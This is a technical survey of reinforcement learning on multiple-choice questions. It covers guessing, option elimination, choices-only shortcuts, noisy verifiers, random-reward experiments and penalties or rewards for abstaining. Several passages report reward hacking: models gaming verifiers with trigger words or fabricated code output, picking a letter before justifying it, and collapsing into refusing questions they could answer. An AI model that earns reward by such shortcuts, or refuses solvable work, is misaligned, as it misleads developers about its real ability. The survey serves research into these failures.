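# Guessing, option elimination and choices-only shortcuts in reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions

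## How a multiple-choice question becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions trains large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, in subjects such as medicine, law and the sciences. The model writes out some reasoning and picks an option. A program compares the chosen letter with the answer key, and the training algorithm then makes responses that ended in the right letter more likely. Nobody has to read the reasoning, which keeps the cost of grading low. But a model can then reach the right letter without working out the answer, and the algorithm reinforces whatever it did instead.

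A multiple-choice question has a stem (the question text) and a list of options. One option, the key, counts as correct, and the others are distractors. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to train a small model on medical examination questions, includes a typical example. A 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, has had burning on urination for a day. She has no fever or tenderness over the kidneys. Which treatment is best? The options are (A) ampicillin, (B) ceftriaxone, (C) ciprofloxacin, (D) doxycycline, (E) nitrofurantoin and (F) none of the above, and the key is E.

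### The reward

Training of this kind belongs to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer and sets the reward. Older methods relied on people who rated responses, or on a second model that had learned to imitate their ratings. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, treat a response as a pair: a reasoning trace *c* (the text before the final answer) and a chosen option *a*. If *o*\* is the key, the reward is

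$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = o^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula does not include the trace *c*, so the reasoning does not affect the reward. A response that correctly explains why nitrofurantoin suits a bladder infection in mid-pregnancy and answers E earns 1. A response that diagnoses pneumonia, recommends nitrofurantoin for it and answers E also earns 1. A careful response that rules out the drugs most likely to harm the fetus but chooses ampicillin (A) earns 0.

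In practice, reward functions usually also check the response's format. Zhang and colleagues' function returns −1 if the response lacks the required tags around its reasoning and answer. Otherwise, it returns 1 for the right letter and 0 for a wrong one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds a format reward to the accuracy reward, with equal weight. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for advanced science and mathematics questions, multiplies an accuracy score by a format score. None of these checks assesses the quality of the reasoning.

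DeepSeek's researchers rewarded only the final answer and left the reasoning unconstrained, because they suspected that reasoning patterns prescribed by humans would limit what the model could discover. They also chose not to use a learned model as judge on reasoning tasks, because they had seen such judges fall to reward hacking, in which responses collect reward without doing the task. Comparing the model's answer letter with the correct one avoids errors of judgment about the letter, but it can still reward a response that reached the right letter without solving the problem.

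### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each response against other responses to the same question. In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train AlphaMed, a medical model, on multiple-choice questions. One training step on the pregnancy question works as follows.

The current model first generates a group of *G* responses to the question, called rollouts, each with its own reasoning and final letter. The rollouts differ because the sampling is random. AlphaMed's training uses eight per question. The reward program then scores each rollout by its final letter. If three of the eight end in E, the correct answer, those three receive a reward of 1 and the other five receive 0.

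Next comes the advantage, which expresses how much better a rollout did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the rollout's own reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in its group. In the example, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each rollout that ended in E has an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the others about −0.77. In general, if a share *p* of the group is right, each right rollout has an advantage of √((1−*p*)/*p*) and each wrong one −√(*p*/(1−*p*)), so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rare. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the step.

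Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower the probability of those in the rest. A limit on the ratio between new and old probabilities, known as clipping, stops any single step from going too far, and DeepSeek's version also penalizes drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so if one of the three successful rollouts contains a false statement about antibiotics, the update makes that statement more likely along with the letter at the end.

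Both projects generate 512 responses per training step. AlphaMed samples eight responses to each of 64 questions, and DeepSeek samples 16 to each of 32.

### Four ways to earn the reward

To solve the question as the examiners intended, a model must reason that the symptoms suggest a bladder infection, that the absence of fever and kidney tenderness makes a deeper infection unlikely, and that nitrofurantoin treats bladder infections and is acceptable at this stage of pregnancy.

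A model that doesn't know the answer can guess. With six options, the chance level (the accuracy of uniform random guessing) is 1/6, or about 17 per cent. A model that always answers E would do as well on this question as one that guessed correctly at random.

Eliminating options improves a model's odds of guessing correctly. Physicians generally avoid ciprofloxacin and doxycycline in pregnancy. A model that knows this but knows nothing about urinary infections can rule out both and pick at random from the remaining four options, with a one-in-four chance of being right. If it also rules out ceftriaxone because it is given by injection, and dismisses "none of the above" as filler, only ampicillin and nitrofurantoin remain, and its chance rises to one in two. It never needs to know what nitrofurantoin is for. Still, knowing which drugs are risky in pregnancy is real medical knowledge that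 a physician would also use, so the line between elimination and solving is blurred.

The options can also reveal what the question is about. Physicians prescribe the other four antibiotics for many kinds of infection, but nitrofurantoin almost only for infections of the lower urinary tract. A model that never saw the stem could notice this difference, infer that the question concerns a urinary infection, and answer E. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, includes a check for this shortcut. Under its first prompt, a model sees only the options, answers using any strategy, and then guesses the missing question. Under a second prompt, a model judges whether the guess matches the original.

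Guo and colleagues use the term spurious reward for a reward that follows a correct choice reached through flawed reasoning. They split the probability of reward into two parts:

$$\Pr[r=1] = \Pr[a=o^* \mid c \text{ sound}]\,\Pr[c \text{ sound}] + \Pr[a=o^* \mid c \text{ flawed}]\,\Pr[c \text{ flawed}]$$

The last product is the spurious part. It tends to be small for open-ended questions, because a faulty argument rarely reaches the right answer by accident, but it can be large when there are only a handful of options. The split assumes that every trace is either sound or flawed. The elimination described above fits that scheme poorly, because the model has a defensible reason for rejecting each option it eliminates but no reason for its final choice.

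### Why these subjects rely on the format

A program can check a mathematical answer by comparing two numbers, and can check code by running tests. A diagnosis, a legal conclusion or an explanation of a chemical mechanism has no such check, because two correct answers may have few words in common. Examining bodies in these fields have already produced many questions with answer keys, and Zhang and colleagues chose such questions because they offer "abundant verifiable labels across many domains".

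Checking a multiple-choice answer only requires comparing two letters, which takes almost no computing. The alternative, having a language model grade free text, is harder. In *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team built a grader to decide whether a model's answer and the reference answer mean the same thing. It was right on 82.7 per cent of 456 hand-labelled cases, which were picked because they were hard for this grader. A second grader that reasons before it decides reached 99.3 per cent, but used a significant amount of computing. Open-ended consultations don't even have a reference answer. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the medical team at the Korean company NAVER graded these against rubrics, which are lists of criteria specific to each conversation.

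A few question sets recur throughout this research, some for training and some only for testing:

- MedQA draws on the United States medical licensing examination. It has 10,178 training questions and 1,273 test questions. There is a popular version with four options, while the original has more, and the pregnancy question comes from the original.
- MedMCQA takes its questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, and PubMedQA asks yes/no questions about biomedical research. A program generated PubMedQA's training questions from article abstracts.
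- MMLU has four options per question and, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes it, spans 57 subjects, law and medicine among them.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options. Its health subset has 818 questions.
- MedXpertQA concentrates on complex clinical reasoning and expert decisions. Liu and colleagues rank it as the hardest of the six medical sets they test on.
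- GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
- *SuperGPQA* (2025) extends the idea to 285 graduate disciplines, clinical medicine included.

### AlphaMed

AlphaMed is the clearest example of a model trained on such questions in their original form. Liu and colleagues trained two general-purpose Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, for 300 steps with GRPO and the letter reward. Unlike AlphaMed, competing medical models were first trained on worked explanations, usually written by a stronger commercial model.

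In a pilot, Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model separately on 1,200 questions from each of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. All three versions improved on all six test sets, including gains of 15.5 points on MedQA and 8.8 on MedXpertQA. They roughly matched or beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which had been trained on explanations from GPT-4o and then against a learned reward model. They also began answering in numbered steps, although they were not rewarded for doing so.

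Doubling the training set raised average accuracy from 58.96 to 59.88 per cent with MedQA and from 57.41 to 58.76 per cent with MedMCQA, but left it almost unchanged with PubMedQA (55.71 to 55.58). Liu and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how informative the questions are, using length as a rough guide, since MedQA's are the longest. They may well be right, but PubMedQA's yes/no questions are also the easiest to guess, and the comparison does not separate the effect of guessing from that of uninformative questions.

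A larger gap in the evidence is that all six test sets ask the model to choose among given answers, just as the training questions do. AlphaMed became much better at such tests, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain comes from medical ability rather than skill with options. Zhang and colleagues had reason to worry about this, because partway through training their own model began giving a letter first and justifying it afterwards.

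### Developers who keep, drop or rewrite the format

Like AlphaMed, DeepSeek-R1 was trained on questions that kept their options. Its training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, nearly half in chemistry and about a third in biology. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise. Some of its 15,000 logic problems were also multiple choice. *Aryabhata 2* also keeps several choice formats, including questions with more than one correct option, and matches the model's answer against the option labels.

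Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) instead excludes multiple-choice and true/false questions from reinforcement learning, because a model can reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning. For the remaining questions, the team has a model guess the answer without any reasoning and discards the question if any of eight guesses is right. A four-option question would usually be discarded under this test, since eight independent random guesses would include the correct answer about 90% of the time. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) removes multiple-choice and yes/no problems from a training set for much the same reason.

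This worry has some direct support. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, gives several examples of responses that choose the right option with reasoning that does not support it, and reports that such cases occur at a non-negligible rate.

Other developers keep the questions and remove the options. The Seed team converts multiple-choice questions to fill-in-the-blank or short-answer form "to eliminate the possibility of guessing". *MindGPT-4ov* (2025) does the same with the logical-reasoning part of its data to limit reward hacking. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, rewrites multiple-choice mathematics problems as statements to make checking more reliable and the problems harder. Mistral's later *Ministral 3* (2026) cites the Magistral pipeline for cleaning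 its training problems but mentions only removing invalid, incomplete and very easy or very hard ones, so it is unclear whether multiple-choice problems were also rewritten.

NAVER's team trains one specialist model on 15,500 MedMCQA questions with their options and another on 9,300 MedQA questions without them. A final model then learns from these and other specialists. The team separates the two formats because choosing from a list and producing an answer without one draw on different information.

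Subject matter explains part of this disagreement. Over 80 per cent of the Seed team's science and mathematics problems are mathematics, and Magistral's conversion covers only mathematics. A mathematics problem usually still works without its options, because the answer is a number that a program can check. In much of chemistry, biology and medicine, a program can't check answers this way, so developers who drop the options need a grader or a reference text that the model can match.

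Guo and colleagues object to removing the answer options, even where that is easy. They argue that experts wrote the distractors to catch particular misconceptions, so a model that picks one gets a reward of zero for a specific error. Rewriting the question without options loses this information and may change the question's meaning. Guo and colleagues think the problem is weak distractors, which developers should repair while keeping the multiple-choice format.

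## What lucky guesses do to the training signal

Guo and colleagues' case for repairing distractors rests on a small model of how often flawed reasoning reaches the key, one of the two factors in the spurious reward. Guo and colleagues write this probability as a mixture:

$$\Pr[a=o^* \mid c \text{ flawed}] = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of options, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of random guessing. At λ = 1, a response with flawed reasoning picks an option uniformly at random, and at λ = 0 it follows a systematic preference. The symbol *s* is the probability that this preference selects the key, given the distractors. It is high when the distractors are easy to dismiss and low when flawed reasoning tends to lead to one of them.

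Suppose λ = 0.5 and *s* = 0.7. With four options, flawed reasoning earns the reward with probability 0.35 + 0.125 = 0.475. Adding six more distractors that leave *s* unchanged lowers this only to 0.40, because the option count affects the guessing term alone. Keeping four options but using distractors strong enough to bring *s* down to 0.2 lowers it to 0.225. (In Guo and colleagues' training runs, too, the number of options had a limited effect.)

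To calculate the spurious reward, we need to know how often the reasoning is flawed. For the table, we assume that 60 per cent of traces are flawed and that every sound trace reaches the correct answer.

| Options and preference | Flawed reasoning picks the key | Spurious reward | Share of all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 4, *s* = 0.7 | 0.475 | 0.285 | 42% |
| *n* = 10, *s* = 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 38% |
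| *n* = 4, *s* = 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.135 | 25% |

So in the first case, about two in five rewards go to flawed reasoning. We can't determine λ and *s* from a pass rate, since many pairs give the same figure (λ = 0 and *s* = 0.475 would also produce the first row). The formula is more useful for distinguishing two remedies, adding options and strengthening the existing ones, than for fitting data.

### Eight guesses at one question

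If a model guesses blindly on a four-option question, the probability that at least one of the eight rollouts in a GRPO group is right is 1 − (3/4)⁸, or 0.90. The probability is 0.57 with ten options, and 0.08 on an open-ended question where a guess is right 1 per cent of the time.

The model can't answer the open-ended question, so its attempts would nearly always get equal rewards and the question would drop out of the training step, as it should. The four-option version produces an update nine times out of ten.

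The most likely result is two right answers. Each lucky rollout then has an advantage of +1.73 and each unlucky one −0.58. If only one guess succeeds, its advantage is +2.65. For comparison, a right answer to a question that the model gets right half the time has an advantage of +1. Giving extra weight to a rare success makes sense if it came from unusually good reasoning, but here it came from chance.

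### What a 25 per cent pass rate means

Training pipelines often choose questions by pass rate, the share of rollouts that earn the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, explains that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all responses have the same reward. A filter like that keeps most four-option questions on which the model is only guessing. A pass rate of 25 per cent on an open-ended problem would mean that the model sometimes finds the solution and could learn to find it more often, but on a four-option question it may be the result of guessing alone.

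The standard correction for chance starts from a simple assumption: the model solves a share *k* of its attempts and guesses uniformly on the rest. Its pass rate is then *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, and solving for *k* gives

$$k = \frac{p - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

The formula turns a raw pass rate of 25 per cent into 0 with four options and about 17 per cent with ten. Its assumption is strong, though. A model that never solves the question but always rules out two of four options, then guesses at random between the other two, has a pass rate of 50 per cent. The formula corrects this only to 33 per cent. A model that tends to pick a strong distractor can have a corrected rate below zero.

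Eight rollouts also give only a rough estimate of a question's pass rate. Blind guessing on a four-option question gets at least four of eight answers right about 11 per cent of the time. If the model is guessing on 2,000 questions in a training set, about 230 of them will have a pass rate of at least 50 per cent in any one run through the set, and correcting each question's pass rate for chance won't remove them. A developer who wants to filter out guesses needs more samples per question, or evidence other than the chosen letter.

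### When luck is only noise

The harm from lucky guesses depends on whether a guess's chance of being right is related to what the trace says. If it is unrelated and every rollout guesses, a trace that diagnoses pneumonia is as likely to end in the right letter as one that diagnoses a bladder infection. The updates that make each kind of trace more or less likely then cancel out over many groups, though they may not cancel within a single step, when the model has drawn only eight rollouts.

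When some rollouts solve the question, lucky guesses shrink the difference in average advantage between sound and flawed reasoning. Suppose that 40 per cent of rollouts in a large group reason soundly and always pick the key. If flawed reasoning never succeeds, sound traces have an average advantage of +1.22 and flawed ones −0.82, a gap of 2.04. If flawed reasoning succeeds a quarter of the time, the averages are +0.90 and −0.60, and the gap falls to 1.51. At the success rate of 0.475 from the earlier example, the gap is 1.13. The updates still favour sound reasoning on average, but the model needs more samples to learn the same amount.

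Lucky guesses affect the final letter differently from the trace. A question's correct letter is the same every time, so even blind guessing teaches the model to answer E to the pregnancy question. If training returns to that question, the model may get it right from then on without having a better reason for its answer.

Researchers who study noisy verifiers, their term for reward programs that make mistakes, have a theory for this kind of luck. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning, then a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive. Let ρ⁺ be the rate at which the verifier rewards responses that don't deserve it and ρ⁻ the rate at which it rejects responses that do. If these errors depend on nothing else about the response, subtracting the group average leaves the true signal multiplied by

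$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another factor. One theoretical analysis considers *J*, the rate at which sound traces earn the reward minus the rate at which unsound ones do. It predicts slower learning when *J* is positive, aimless drift when it is zero and collapse when it is negative. If sound traces always earn the reward and the rest are blind guesses among *n* options, *J* is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for a yes/no question, 0.75 for four options and 0.9 for ten. Since *J* is then never below 0.5, guessing should slow learning but not prevent it, on this theory.

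Some experiments fit the theory well. When one team flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which makes *J* only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on the mathematics test MATH-500, compared with 75.85 per cent without the flips. But in the same study Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, where *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay. In another study, flipping the rewards for 10 per cent of individual responses lowered a model's score by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping them for 15 per cent of whole groups lowered it by under 2. In experiments on code generation, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same *J*. Lucky guesses affect individual responses and are all false positives, so the more reassuring figures are probably a little too optimistic for multiple-choice training.

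### When luck has a method

A shortcut that succeeds more often than the model's other attempts is no longer noise, and GRPO reinforces it as it would a skill. In a large group with pass rate *P*, a strategy that succeeds at rate *g* has an average advantage of

$$\frac{g - P}{\sqrt{P(1-P)}}$$

which is positive whenever *g* exceeds *P*. Suppose a model mostly guesses at a difficult set of four-option questions and has a pass rate of 30 per cent. Ruling out two options and tossing a coin succeeds half the time, so its average advantage is +0.44 and the model learns to do it more. On questions where the pass rate is already 80 per cent, the same strategy has an advantage of −0.75 and the model learns to avoid it. Shortcuts therefore gain most on the questions that the model can't yet solve, which are the ones a developer would most like it to learn from.

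Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones in a setting where they controlled both. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced errors into the verifier. Random errors mostly delayed learning and left the final accuracy much the same. False positives that the model could learn to trigger had other effects, depending on the trigger:

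- When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close to the right one, nearly every rollout earned the reward by about step 50. The groups then held almost no contrast, and accuracy stalled.
- When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model opened with that word and went on to do mostly correct arithmetic. Accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent, by Gupta and Joshi's account, against 85.6 with an accurate verifier.
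- When the trigger was "python", the model wrote Python-like code, which nothing executed, and made up an output. Accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

The damage depended on how common the trigger was at the start and on its conditional advantage, which is roughly how much better rollouts with the trigger did than those without it. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the damage poorly, and training could collapse even when that rate was very low. A trigger that produced a reward only half the time did not become more common during training.

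None of these tasks had answer options, so they can only suggest what happens on multiple-choice questions. The near-miss case looks closest to elimination, since in both the model gets full credit for partial knowledge and the reward does little to teach it the rest. The half-time trigger shows that models don't pick up every shortcut, and that whether they learn one depends on what else they can do.

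Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask when the share of undeserved rewards grows as training goes on. They divide responses into correct ones (*G*), accepted errors (*H*) and rejected ones (*N*). For multiple-choice training these could be right letters with sound reasoning, right letters with flawed reasoning, and wrong letters. Let *v* stand for the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make a group more likely. The share *q* of accepted responses that are errors grows if and only if

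$$(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N) + q\,\lVert v_H - v_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, and at fixed directions it grows with *q*, so accepted errors can lead to more accepted errors. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if changes that make correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones also make accepted errors more likely relative to correct responses. If it is negative enough, the share of errors shrinks. The analysis assumes smooth, noiseless training, and the condition can hold at one moment and fail at the next. The analysis therefore explains how a shortcut could take over but doesn't predict that it will.

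Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the complete training record (prompts, responses, rewards, gradients) whether accepted errors exist, because the record would look the same whichever accepted responses were wrong. A rising reward curve on multiple-choice questions could therefore reflect better reasoning or better shortcuts. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as someone checking the reasoning in a sample of rewarded responses. They call these checks audits. In their experiments, which include one language model, a correction based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and raised correctness.

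### Training on random rewards

If every rollout guesses, the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning trace, and theory predicts no improvement in reasoning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) effectively tested the extreme version of this by training models on open-ended mathematics problems with GRPO and giving each response a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, regardless of its content. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. A reward probability of 0.3, close to the success rate of guessing among four options, eventually worked about as well as 0.5.

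The gains didn't carry over to most other models. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended. The other reward schemes changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on it by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to something the Qwen model already did. It wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were far more accurate than the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6 per cent.

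Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping allows a random reward to strengthen a habit even though the average advantage is zero. With a limit of 20 per cent per step, a token with probability 0.02 stops receiving upward pushes at 0.024. A token with probability 0.85 would reach its ceiling only at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its upward pushes. Common behaviour would then gain at the expense of rare behaviour. When they turned clipping off, the steady gains disappeared, though single runs still rose or fell by chance. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* gives this clipping bias as the main explanation.

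Papers disagree about whether clipping explains the gains from training on random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping is too rare to account for them and that, under random rewards, it mainly changes entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The paper proposes instead that random rewards do less harm to an accurate model because it produces few wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds that only clipping can make random rewards push a model in a consistent direction, and finds that the direction depends on the probabilities the model learned in pretraining. A model with random initial weights didn't show the same drift.

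*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random or wrong rewards push Qwen2.5 towards retrieving memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi report evidence of contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8 per cent.

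Contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, since Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on arithmetic problems that they generated themselves. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun training on more specialized text. Both versions learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points from one set of responses and 2.9 from the other, while the later version gained 4.5 and 13.7. The best run took the later version from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent. Since the responses were identical, their accuracy can't explain why the later version gained more.

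In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. One version of the model rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but stayed between 14.5 and 23 without it. They conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability that the model already has but doesn't reliably use, provided the prompt elicits it. I put more weight on their averages than on their best runs, which are the luckiest of 16 or 32 attempts.

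A model can improve after training on multiple-choice questions it was only guessing at, even if the questions taught it nothing. Training a second copy on random rewards as a control would show how much of the gain comes from the procedure alone. AlphaMed's gains probably have another source, since it started from Llama 3.1 models, which got little from random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments. However, Mao and colleagues found the same dependence on the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, and all of these experiments concern mathematics rather than medicine.

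### Penalties for wrong answers

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by subtracting marks. With *n* options, a penalty of 1/(*n* − 1) for each wrong answer gives a blind guess an expected score of zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot 1 - \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1} = 0$$

In GRPO this penalty has no effect if right and wrong are the only outcomes. In the group of eight with two lucky guesses, rewards of 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Rewards of 1 and −1/3 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.577, which gives the same advantages. They match because subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale.

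*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for noisy verifiers. Its correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the reward and divides by *J*, which is one minus the false-positive and false-negative rates. If the false-positive rate is 1/*n* and there are no false negatives, the corrected reward is 1 for a right answer and −1/(*n* − 1) for a wrong one, which is exactly the examiners' penalty. Cai and colleagues note that group normalization would erase this correction, so they use the corrected reward in place of the normalized advantage. On average, training then reinforces sound reasoning and has no effect on blind guessing. The correction assumes that the error rate doesn't depend on the content of the response, and elimination violates that assumption.

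A penalty can matter in ordinary GRPO once there is a third outcome, such as declining to answer for a reward of 0. With four options and the examiners' penalty of 1/3 for a wrong answer, a blind guess also has an expected reward of 0, so the model gains nothing by guessing instead of abstaining. It still has an incentive to eliminate options, because the expected reward of a guess rises to 1/3 − (2/3)(1/3) = 1/9 after it rules out one option and to 1/3 after it rules out two.

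A harsher penalty discourages more guesses. If a wrong answer loses *w* points, answering has a positive expected reward only when the probability of being right exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*). The examiners' penalty for four options puts this threshold at 1/4. A penalty of 1/2 raises it to 1/3, so guessing after eliminating one option has an expected reward of zero. A penalty of 1 raises it to 1/2, which also reduces the expected reward of guessing between two options to zero.

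### Rewarding "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried this on MedMCQA. They trained two small models with GRPO, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option and telling the models to choose it unless they were certain. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and abstaining earned an amount they varied. The second column below gives the probability of being right at which answering and abstaining earn the same reward on average.

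| Reward for abstaining | Break-even | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The rewards in the first row are equivalent to the examiners' penalty, because shifting and rescaling them gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1/3 for a wrong one. Both models abstained about 7 per cent of the time before training with these rewards, and neither abstained afterwards.

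In the lower rows, the result depends sharply on the model. Without the extra option, Granite got 46.8 per cent of the questions right. Once the break-even point passed 46.8 per cent, Granite could do better by refusing every question than by answering every question, and it ended up refusing most of them. Qwen started at 67.5 per cent, above every break-even point in the table, and kept answering more than half the questions.

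In the last row, Qwen got 10.3 per cent of questions wrong after training, down from 27.3 per cent for the untrained model with the same option to abstain. Its right answers fell by about as much, from 65.4 to 48.0 per cent. If it had stopped making only blind guesses among four choices, it should have lost one right answer for every three wrong ones. So the training probably suppressed a good deal of real knowledge too. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage is uncertain by several points.

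Part of the difficulty is that GRPO scores each response relative to others in its group. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a response that abstains with one that is wrong. If both earn −1, they have the same advantage, so training doesn't favor either one. If abstaining earns 0 instead, it has the higher advantage. In *TruthRL*'s experiments, the two-valued reward, which scores abstaining the same as a wrong answer, soon drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-valued reward, which scores it as 0, preserved some of it.

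*KARL* (2026) describes how rewarding abstention above wrong answers can make a model abstain too often. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever it earns more than a wrong answer. If six of eight rollouts are wrong and two abstain, the advantages are −0.58 for the wrong answers and +1.73 for the abstentions, however small the difference in reward. Such groups are common early in training, so the model abstains more and more, until every rollout in a group abstains and there is no difference in reward to learn from.

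*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this collapse into refusal mathematically. The collapse requires, among other things, that answering every question loses marks on average and that the decision to answer depends on features shared across questions, so that learning to refuse hard questions also makes the model refuse easy ones. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, doesn't help because its gradient shrinks at the same rate as the reward's as refusal becomes nearly certain. Within ten training steps, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters had stopped answering questions that it could still solve.

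The examiners' penalty is mild enough to avoid the first condition for any model that scores above chance, but GRPO distorts the penalty in another way. Che and colleagues show that once a model rarely answers, a group usually contains at most one answer. In a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty. The model therefore learns to answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. For a penalty of 1/3, this raises the threshold from 1/4 to 1/2, so a model that has ruled out one option learns to abstain even though guessing would raise its expected score. For a harsh penalty of 4.5, the threshold falls from 0.82 to 1/2, so the model learns to answer in some cases where abstaining would give a higher expected score.

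The reward for abstaining can vary by question instead of being fixed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information, sets the base reward for refusing at one minus an adjusted version of the model's success rate on that question, and lowers it when the model refuses too often. The model therefore gains by refusing questions it usually gets wrong and loses by refusing those it usually gets right. On multiple-choice questions, the success rate would first need a correction for chance, because lucky guesses would inflate it and make the reward for refusing too low.

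### Scoring confidence

Che and colleagues' own remedy is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence. The developer adds abstention only after training, by discarding answers below some level of confidence. The confidence *c* receives a Brier score, 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model maximizes its expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. For a blind guess among four options, reporting 0.25 gives an expected score of 0.81, while reporting 1 gives 0.25.

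The training reward also includes credit for a right answer. If that credit is one point, a solver who is certain and right earns 2. An honest guesser who reports 0.25 earns 1.44 when lucky and 0.94 when unlucky, and a bluffer who reports 1 earns 2 when lucky and 0 when not. A lucky guess still earns the honest guesser more than an unlucky one, but the difference is half what it would be if only correctness were rewarded. Because these rewards take more than two values, group normalization can't reduce them to right and wrong. Che and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered in experiments with two sizes of model. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, had only one training run.

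Scoring a model on its stated confidence handles lucky guesses better than it handles shortcuts. A model that infers the correct answer from the wording of the options may be right 90 per cent of the time. If it reports a confidence of 0.9, it earns the same score as an equally reliable model that works out the diagnosis.

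## Whether more options help

Adding options makes lucky guesses rarer. Guo and colleagues tested whether it also improves training by varying only the number of options. Their models mostly did best on tests with about as many options as the training questions. Training with more than four options brought little general improvement.

### Five versions of the same questions

Guo and colleagues took the ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and removed duplicates, which left 9,417. They split these at random into 8,004 for training and 1,413 for testing. To make versions with two, four, six and eight options, they kept each question's correct answer and drew distractors at random from the original nine. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B separately on each version, using GRPO with eight rollouts per question, and tested every trained model on all five versions of the test set.

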